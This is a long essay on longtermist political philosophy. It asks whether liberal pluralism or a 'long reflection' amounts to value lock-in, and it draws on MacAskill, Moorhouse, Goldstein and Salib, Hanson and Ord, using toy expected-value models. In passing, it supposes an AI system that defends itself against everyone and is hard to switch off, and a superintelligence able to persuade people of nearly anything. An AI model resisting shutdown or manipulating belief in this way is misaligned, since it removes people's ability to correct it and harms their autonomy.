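One reason to mind losing a unified future is that the best futures might require devoting nearly all resources to something quite specific. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a version of this claim in *No Easy Eutopia*. They measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and "near-best" if it is worth more than 0.9.

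MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and there is little suffering. They think this society, which many liberals would call mostly great, could still lose most of the possible value through a mistake its inhabitants never noticed, such as treating digital beings badly or misunderstanding what makes a life go well. If more good lives make the world better in proportion to their number, staying small would also be a huge loss. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

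A future's value can be modeled as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. If the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, they average 0.78, but the future's value is only 0.02 because one low score makes the whole product small. With five factors that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value is 1/32, or about 0.03. The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value, which people could easily produce. The omission matters for unification because a world united behind a terrible idea might be far worse than an empty one.

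Suppose only a narrow range of outcomes comes close to the best possible, and ten groups with different values each control a tenth of all resources. One group uses its share in the best possible way, while the others get only a thousandth as much value from each unit of resources. Together they achieve 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10% of the possible value.

But putting one group in charge would not help by itself. If one of the ten took everything, each with equal probability, there would be a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of one worth a thousandth as much. The expected value would still be about 10% of the best future's. Putting one group in charge is better than dividing the resources only if the group with the right values is more likely to end up in charge than its share of the resources would suggest. Good arguments might give that group such an advantage, but conquest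 probably wouldn't, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win by force.

The loss from division also depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. If the other nine groups got half as much value from each unit instead of a thousandth, the divided future would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55% of the best one, and would count as mostly great. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open how much better the best uses are. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second, which suggests that the best experiences may be exceptional. On the other hand, what people feel often grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, as with light and sound. We can't infer much from any of this evidence about minds that don't exist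 yet.

A small fraction of an enormous value can still be large. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth as much as the best one need not be barren or hollow. The present world, even without any of its suffering, might achieve as small a fraction of the value that is possible.

### Trade and compromise

A divided future might achieve much more if its groups traded. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want the common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The believers in the valley would be even easier to satisfy, since they want only one quiet place. Groups could also share resources by creating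 what the essay calls a hybrid good. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise.

Trade works less well between groups that each want as much as possible of something very specific. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship. Neither would gain from a compromise, because no act of worship can serve both gods. Each might gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

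Goldstein and Salib reply that even groups like these can gain from specialising. One civilisation could work on propulsion while another learned to turn matter into computers. Both would benefit from working faster, because the universe's expansion puts more of it out of reach every year. New inventions would also let everyone do more with what they already had. This is a good answer to the claim that trade would stop altogether, but a weaker one to the narrow-target argument. If specialising made all ten groups in the earlier example 20% more productive, the total would rise from about 10% to 12% of what was originally possible, and nine-tenths of the resources would still go to almost worthless ends.

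Bargaining can also make things worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gave her some of his resources. He would be worse off if he gave in, and even worse off if he refused and she carried out the threat. Liberals would presumably want to outlaw such threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or whether such a system would last. They also warn that majorities might ban things that minorities value highly, and that trade will help less if power is concentrated in a few people, because those few are less likely to include someone who would bargain for the right values.

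MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. After considering the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, including those about trade, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. According to the essay, trade among people with different values is the most likely way to hit a narrow target, under the right conditions. So the narrow-target argument gives liberals a reason to spread power widely and keep bargaining honest, which many already want to do, but it is only a weak case for unifying everything.

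### When closing off a future is a loss

It is sometimes good to close off a future, such as one with slavery. Anyone who objects to liberal pluralism as a form of lock-in therefore needs some reason to value the futures that liberals would exclude.

Schmidt's long-term liberalism could supply an objection to closing off any future, since later generations would not be free to choose it. But a permanent hierarchy would take far more choices away from the people at the bottom of it than excluding it would take from later generations. Concern for freedom therefore usually supports excluding the futures that liberals most want to exclude.

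A better reason is that people might learn that an excluded future was the best one. Suppose, for illustration, that a plural future is worth 60. A unified future, in which everyone pursues one conception of the good, is worth 100 if that conception is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chance that it is right is 30%, so the unified future is worth 30 on average, and anyone who had to choose today should choose the plural one. But suppose that waiting will reveal whether the conception is right. People who keep both futures open can then unify if it is right and stay plural if it isn't, which is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 on average, 12 more than if they had closed off the unified future.

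Keeping the unified future open can be dangerous, because someone might impose it before anyone knows whether it is good. If the chance of this is p, keeping both futures open is worth 72 × (1 − p) + 30 × p, or 72 − 42p. Closing off the unified future is worth 60, so it is the better choice once p exceeds 12/42, or about 29%, even though the unified future might have been the best one.

The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

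| Assumptions | Value of keeping both open if nobody imposes unity | Value if someone imposes unity early | Closing is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72 | 30 | 29% |
| Waiting has only a 50% chance of revealing the answer | 66 | 30 | 17% |
| The wrong unified future is worth −100 instead of 0 | 72 | −40 | 11% |
| The conception has only a 10% chance of being right | 64 | 10 | 7% |

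Slavery is the extreme case. If there is no chance that it will turn out to be right, there is no benefit in keeping it possible, and any risk that someone will impose it is a reason to close it off. A world united by a peaceful faith is different, because even people who reject that faith should admit that they might be wrong.

The risk that someone imposes the unified future also accumulates over time. If it is 0.1% a year, p passes 29% after about 340 years. In that case, keeping the option open is worthwhile only if people are likely to learn the answer before then, and philosophers have already argued about the good life for much longer than 340 years.

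Liberals can sometimes keep a future partly open. For example, they could prevent anyone from imposing a faith but let missionaries try to persuade the whole world, which would lower p and keep much of the benefit of waiting. They could do something similar for a civilisation devoted to one conception of the good, at least until thousands of owners had secure claims to the stars. But they could not do this for a permanent hierarchy, because a hierarchy that people remained free to end would not be permanent.

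## Liberal pluralism and the long reflection compared

Keeping a unified future open is worthwhile only if people are likely to learn whether it would be good before somebody imposes it. The long reflection is a plan for making that happen, but it requires someone with enough power to stop everyone else from taking irreversible steps in the meantime. Anyone who accuses liberals of lock-in while favouring a long reflection therefore has to answer the same charge.

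### The same questions for both

| Question | Liberal pluralism | Long reflection |
|---|---|---|
| What does it fix? | Elections, individual rights and usually markets | Safety, free debate and restraint about irreversible steps, and later perhaps one answer about the good |
| When? | Once liberal values guide everyone with much power, with no closing date | When the restraint begins, and again when people act on a verdict |
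| Who enforces it? | Courts, police and voters in many countries, perhaps with AI systems | An authority or alliance that can stop anyone from acting early |
| Who loses out? | Would-be theocrats, dictators and caste rulers | The same people, and anyone who wants to settle space or redesign humanity now |
| What becomes unreachable? | Permanent hierarchy and, in practice, most futures with a single purpose | Little before the verdict, but possibly everything the verdict rejects afterwards |
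| What could end it? | Voters, coups, invasion or gradual drift | A verdict, a group that breaks the restraint, or a loss of interest in the project |

The forum post *What is existential security* explains Ord's sequence of three phases, in which humanity first makes itself safe, then undertakes the long reflection, and only then tries to achieve its potential. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects several estimates of how long the reflection should last, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion in 2018 that it might take a million years. A pause of several million years would probably count as a lock-in by itself, even if the reflection never reached a verdict, but 300 years would be far too short.

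The proposals also differ in what people may do with their conclusions. Someone taking part in a long reflection could argue that humanity should become a theocracy, and if nearly everyone came to agree, a theocracy might follow. In a permanent liberal order, people could make the same argument and win it, but they couldn't then abolish elections. But humanity might be unable to undo a theocracy it had chosen by mistake, while people in the liberal order would go on correcting its smaller mistakes.

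### The liberal conditions of a long reflection

Nobody could trust the verdict of a long reflection if dissenters were afraid to speak. If one faction controlled the newspapers or the AI systems that people consulted, the verdict would mostly match that faction's views. No group could be free to act before the reflection ended, because one that seized power or filled the galaxy with its own settlements would make further debate pointless.

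MacAskill's practical suggestions are accordingly quite liberal. In *How to make the future better*, he proposes that armed forces get their AI from several suppliers, that several branches of government oversee it, and that citizens have superintelligent advisers to help them keep power widely distributed. Schmidt similarly argues that longtermists should be liberals, particularly when uncertain about the facts and morality.

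A well-run long reflection would, while it lasted, look much like a liberal society with a few extra prohibitions. It would keep the same theocrats from power, and the faith in the valley would do no better under it than in a liberal society.

Hanson thinks enforcing the extra prohibitions would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war. In a 2021 article, which the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes at length, he points out that people's small choices tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He thinks the coordination needed to prevent all such changes for centuries would deserve the name "world government". This is awkward for MacAskill because, according to Reason, his book lists the establishment of a world government among the possible causes of value lock-in.

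A commenter on the post replied that a long reflection could permit many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it barred those that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much people would give up to undo a change, and that if they would give up anything, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. He is right that there is no sharp line, but some changes would clearly be very hard to reverse. Spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light would be nearly impossible to catch, and an AI system that could defend itself against everyone would be about as hard to switch off.

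A ban on a few things like these would need inspectors, but not a government that supervised everything else. The Antarctic Treaty has kept countries from making new claims to the continent since 1961 without a world government. But Antarctica is an easier case, because it is not very profitable and nobody expects to control the future by seizing it.

Hanson also fears that the pause would never end. People who had grown up in a world of discussion might come to see it as the proper way to live, and if ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going. If a reflection had a 1% chance of ending in each year of its first century, and that yearly chance halved every century as people got used to waiting, there would be about a 13% chance that it never ended. Its founders could set a closing date, but then people might have to act before they had an answer.

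Another difficulty is that Ord's phases put safety before reflection. As the EA Forum entry points out, making humanity safe would probably take large and irreversible decisions about global governance, cognitive enhancement and space, and these are the same decisions the reflection is for. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) raises the same problem and suggests that people may need a real setting to do moral philosophy. If so, a society whose members try out different ways of life will learn more than one that mostly debates them, which counts in favour of liberal pluralism.

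Ord can reply that some safety measures are less permanent than others. In *The Precipice* he suggests that humanity's commitment to avoiding catastrophe could be very hard to overturn, like a constitution, without being strictly permanent. That would help, though the countries that wrote the safety rules would still begin the reflection with an advantage.

A long reflection might also end without anyone announcing a verdict. In their Forethought essay, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe people who first make their society stable and then reflect for hundreds of years, becoming so confident in their values that they are less and less likely to change them. If all of humanity took part, they write, this might look like a long reflection. By their definition it would end in lock-in, and so would a liberal society whose citizens slowly stopped disagreeing.

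### The case for markets and democracy in the far future

Goldstein and Salib don't think that humanity needs a special period of reflection. *Liberalism Forever* considers whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would survive advanced AI, space settlement and explosive growth. In a 2026 interview, they took as their "null hypothesis" that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of the answers.

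Goldstein and Salib's first argument for markets is that prices bring together information that no single person has. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and builders who know nothing about mining switch to something else. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Goldstein and Salib doubt that an advanced AI could replace markets in drawing this information out of people, even though it could process economic data far better than Soviet planners did. Many people don't know how much they would pay for a shorter commute until they face a real choice. On a stronger version of this view, the information doesn't exist until they choose.

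The second argument is that markets allocate goods efficiently. Economists have proved that competitive trade without market failures reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Even a perfect AI planner could not improve on that, although it might be cheaper to run. Goldstein and Salib expect several market failures to shrink, because AI should make it easier to detect fraud, enforce contracts and measure pollution, and because people who expect to live for thousands of years will have selfish reasons to look after the future. Their third argument is that competition rewards firms for inventing things.

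Efficiency in this sense is a low standard, since a world where one person owns everything can meet it. Goldstein and Salib rely on democratic governments to tax the rich and help the poor, so their case for markets depends on their case for democracy.

They give five arguments for democracy and expect one to weaken, the argument that a majority judges better than an individual. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, and judge independently, the majority has about a 98% chance of picking it. If better technology made each voter 99% reliable, the majority would be only slightly more reliable than a single voter.

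Another argument comes from selectorate theory in political science, which predicts that leaders who need many supporters will provide more public goods. Suppose that a dictator has $1 billion to spend and needs the support of 1,000 officers, who can get $1 million each. An elected leader with the same budget who needs five million voters could give them only $200 each, and would do better to spend the money on hospitals worth $500 to every voter.

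Democracy also makes promises believable. When the poor threaten a revolution, the rich can offer to share their wealth, but they could withdraw the offer once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes that much harder. The other two arguments are that democracies help people with different values compromise and that they correct errors. Goldstein and Salib think error correction will matter more in the future, because the range of possible policies will be wider and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad one in place for longer.

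Some researchers fear that governments funded by taxes on AI will ignore their citizens, as some oil states do. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil, whereas a state that taxed privately owned AI would still need the cooperation of the AI's owners. That dependence protects citizens best if many of them own some of the AI.

In the interview, however, Goldstein and Salib accept that AGI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would not need 1,000 officers, let alone five million voters. This is a large concession, because the arguments about public spending and revolution both assume that rulers depend on people or at least fear them. *Liberalism Forever* answers that new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI agents might want a share of the wealth themselves. Both may be true, but neither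 offers much reassurance that democracy will last. Goldstein and Salib's case is strongest for countries that are already liberal when advanced AI arrives and stay that way.

### Whether separated powers prevent lock-in

Much of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* concerns a "dominant institution", one whose military and economic power nobody can contest. Goldstein and Salib object that no such institution has ever existed and that liberal societies have many ways to prevent one, including regular elections, separated powers and individual rights. They see no obvious way for one to arise if AGI appears in liberal democracies, because the other centres of power would have little reason to agree to it.

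This is a good argument against expecting a takeover, but lock-in doesn't require a takeover. A thousand governments that kept one another in check and all believed in elections could still meet the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use. They also think lock-in may not require a dominant institution in practice. Values might stabilise by default once ageing and new technology no longer disrupted them, provided AI systems reliably kept their goals and no set of values gave its holders much of an advantage.

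Separated powers may well protect people from a lock-in of one dictator's values, which is probably the worst kind. But that doesn't rebut the charge that liberal pluralism is itself a lock-in, because separated powers that worked for millions of years would help to lock it in.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that rival groups would want AI systems to enforce a permanent bargain between them, since contracts, elections and laws already let people make commitments. This argument is persuasive for groups within one country, but two great powers have more reason to want such a bargain because they have no court above them.

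They also reply that lock-in may not matter much if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, because a society with frozen values could still have efficient markets and a good democratic government. Here they disagree with Carlsmith, who assumes that a good future needs at least some powerful agents who care about good things.

This reply is less useful to liberals than it appears. If frozen values are harmless as long as people get what they want, a contented theocracy may be harmless too, and liberals lose one of their main objections to it. Markets also respond only to those who can pay. In 1750, traders bought and sold enslaved people whose wishes had no influence on the price, and ending that trade required other people to decide that those wishes mattered. If a future society owned digital minds that could suffer, it might need a similar change, which frozen values would prevent.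 A long reflection would also try to settle whether welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences.

### A halt to growth, a debate already under way, or a handover to AI

Goldstein and Salib aren't sure what the long reflection would involve, so they consider three possibilities.

A long reflection might mean halting growth. They calculate that an economy growing by 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years (more precisely, about 369). Growth on that scale changes society radically, so they conclude that people could spend 200 years preparing for such change only by first preventing it, which would mean blocking even modest growth. They also ask whether a reflection would require bans on space settlement and AI development.

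The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that growth and reflection are incompatible. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that life and progress in most areas would continue during the reflection. A ban on leaving the solar system, for example, would still leave a lot of room for growth. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take more than 1,000 years to match the Sun's output. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, it would take about 117 years, so how long people could comfortably reflect depends on how fast the economy grows.

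Growth of 3% a year can't last long. After 10,000 years, output would be about 10^128 times what it is now, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A liberal order that lasted a million years would grow far more slowly for nearly all of that time, so a conflict between reflection and rapid growth would be temporary.

The objection is partly right. Two centuries of growth would change people's habits, families and beliefs, and, as Hanson says, nobody could undo most of these changes. Those who finished the reflection would differ from those who began it in ways nobody had chosen. But the same would happen in a liberal society without a reflection, so this is a reason to expect less from the reflection rather than to reject it.

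The two sides still disagree about a few decisions. Goldstein and Salib would let people acquire and trade property in space, and they suspect this would produce too much growth to be compatible with a long reflection. Ord and MacAskill would wait before allowing such property claims. Waiting is much more valuable if distant stars are easy to defend, since a bad first allocation would then be hard to correct.

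Alternatively, the reflection might have begun long ago. Liberal societies have debated values and revised their conclusions for centuries, and Goldstein and Salib ask what fundamentally new processes anyone is proposing. A defender of the long reflection can answer that waiting before acting would be new. The United States, for example, built and used nuclear weapons before its public had any chance to discuss them. Ord has also said that political debate today falls well short of what a reflection would need, which is a reason to improve debate whether or not anyone calls the result a reflection.

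Finally, people might hand the reflection to an artificial superintelligence. It could do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour, so nobody would have to give up growth while waiting. Goldstein and Salib point out that its verdicts might differ greatly from what people believe. Forcing society to obey those verdicts would be illiberal. If the AI could only propose ideas and argue for them in public, Goldstein and Salib suspect it might convince few people and so have little effect.

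Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger, is more hopeful. In a conversation with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, he argued that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He thinks locking in current human values would be a catastrophe, and that steering nowhere in particular, as some people would describe liberal pluralism, is barely better. They also discussed electing AI representatives and whether a handover should be reversible.

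A reversible handover is a fairly good answer to the dilemma. Voters could let an AI decide some questions for ten years and then judge the results, much as Popper wanted them to judge a government. But this would not work for irreversible decisions, which are the ones the long reflection is for. Goldstein and Salib may also be worrying about the wrong failure. A superintelligence might be able to convince people of nearly anything, in which case the freedom to reject its advice would protect them very little.

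### A small chance of half the possible value

Goldstein and Salib separately object to viatopia, the halfway society of which the long reflection is one version. Under MacAskill's formal definition, a viatopia must have at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine two strategies.

Goldstein and Salib compare an illiberal strategy with a liberal one. In the illiberal strategy, a small group of people with good morals seizes power and ends democracy. It has a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum. The liberal strategy is certain to produce a society worth 45%. The liberal strategy is far better on average, because the seizure of power has an expected value of only 10% of the maximum (0.2 × 50%). But only the seizure of power could reach the threshold for viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib don't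 know which strategy someone aiming at viatopia would recommend.

The example shows that people shouldn't simply maximise their chance of passing a threshold, but MacAskill never says that they should. In his Forethought essay, he compares people seeking a viatopia to lost adventurers who move to higher ground to survey the land. They would be foolish to take a path that gave them a better view but an 80% chance of falling off a cliff. *How to make the future better* also suggests ways to prevent seizures of power.

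The comparison depends heavily on the 45% figure. If the liberal strategy were worth only 8%, which is within MacAskill's range of 5% to 10% for the average future, trying to seize power would be worth more, at 10%, assuming a failed attempt is worth nothing. But a failed attempt could easily leave a cruel dictator in charge. If failure were worth −5%, the attempt would be worth 0.2 × 50% − 0.8 × 5%, or 6%, which is less than the liberal strategy's 8%.

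Goldstein and Salib say they would accept a liberal order that achieved only 10% of the possible value if no other institutions could do better. A defender of the long reflection thinks a liberal society that also held back from a few irreversible steps could do better, an option that Goldstein and Salib's example doesn't include.

### What "you too" can show

Liberals object that a long reflection could end in a lock-in, and defenders of the reflection can reply that liberal pluralism is a lock-in too. This reply works well against anyone who claims neutrality, since neither side can claim merely to leave the future open.

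Schliesser has a related complaint that MacAskill presumes, in part, to legislate for humanity without authority or consent from the living. Goldstein and Salib are open to the same complaint because they recommend institutions for much of the reachable universe. But elections at least give the living repeated chances to consent. A long reflection could do this too, if people voted periodically on whether to continue it.

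The reply doesn't show that the two lock-ins are equally bad. A ban on lorries at night and a ban on leaving the house both restrict movement, but the second restricts far more. A theocrat could use the same reply to argue that, since everyone locks something in, it might as well be the true religion. To choose between lock-ins, people have to compare how much each one fixes, how likely it is to be wrong and how hard it would be to undo.

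On those points, the long reflection probably has the advantage over liberal pluralism only if people are good at finding moral answers. Suppose that a lasting plural order is worth 60, and that a reflection ends in a verdict worth 100 if it is right and 20 if it is wrong. Suppose also that the reflection carries an extra 10% risk, because people would want to seize the authority enforcing the restraint, and that the outcome is worth 0 if somebody does so before the verdict. If q is the chance that the verdict is right, the reflection is worth 0.9 × (20 + 80q), which is more than the plural order only if q is above about 58%. If the extra risk of capture is 30%, q has to be above about 82%.

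These figures are invented, and they are unfair to the reflection in one respect. People who had reflected for centuries might conclude that they still didn't know the answer, or that a plural society was best, and could then keep the plural order. If they acted only when they had good reason to be confident, the reflection could be worthwhile even if it rarely produced an answer, though after waiting so long they would need unusual self-restraint.

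### Positions in between

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested aiming for viatopia "all the way down", meaning a society that keeps improving and never gives a final answer about how to live. This removes the danger of a mistaken final answer, but it makes the long reflection very similar to liberal pluralism. It could then also be accused of lock-in, because people who were convinced of an answer could never make it permanent. Another reader doubted that humanity could agree on anything significant. If that is true, a long reflection would never reach a final answer, even if its founders had planned for one.

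An endless reflection would still differ from liberal pluralism if it kept the restraint on irreversible steps. People who care about the whole future equally may think they lose little by delay. A delay of 10,000 years uses up only a thousandth of one percent of a billion years, so even a tiny improvement in the outcome would make up for it. But an endless delay would be a substantial loss, because nobody would ever use the distant stars.

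Instead, people could confine the reflection to irreversible decisions and leave everything else to ordinary politics and markets. This seems the most practical version, and it largely avoids the objection about growth. As with a constitutional rule against irreversible acts, the hard part is deciding what to include. A commenter on the post about Hanson pointed out that people would never accept a ban on living past 120 while philosophers debated it. He is surely right, but a cure for ageing would also help dictators stay in power. If the list exempted everything people badly wanted, it might miss some of the most important irreversible changes.

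Liberals could also schedule reviews of their own foundations. New York's constitution requires the state to ask voters every twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise it, and in 2017 more than 80% of those who answered said no. A convention there couldn't abolish elections, because the US Constitution would still apply. A worldwide liberal order could give its reviewers more freedom. They might let a willing region try another form of government for thirty years, with a guaranteed right to leave, so that people could compare elections with an alternative in practice.

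Repeated reviews could end liberalism by mistake, and this risk grows over time. Suppose a review takes place every fifty years. If liberalism is mistaken, each review has a 5% chance of revealing this and ending liberalism, so the chance of correcting the mistake within 1,000 years is about 64%. If liberalism is right, each review has only a 0.5% chance of ending it by mistake, but over 10,000 years that adds up to about 63%. A mistaken decision would matter much less if the new rulers also had to hold the next review, but whether they did would depend on who could make them.
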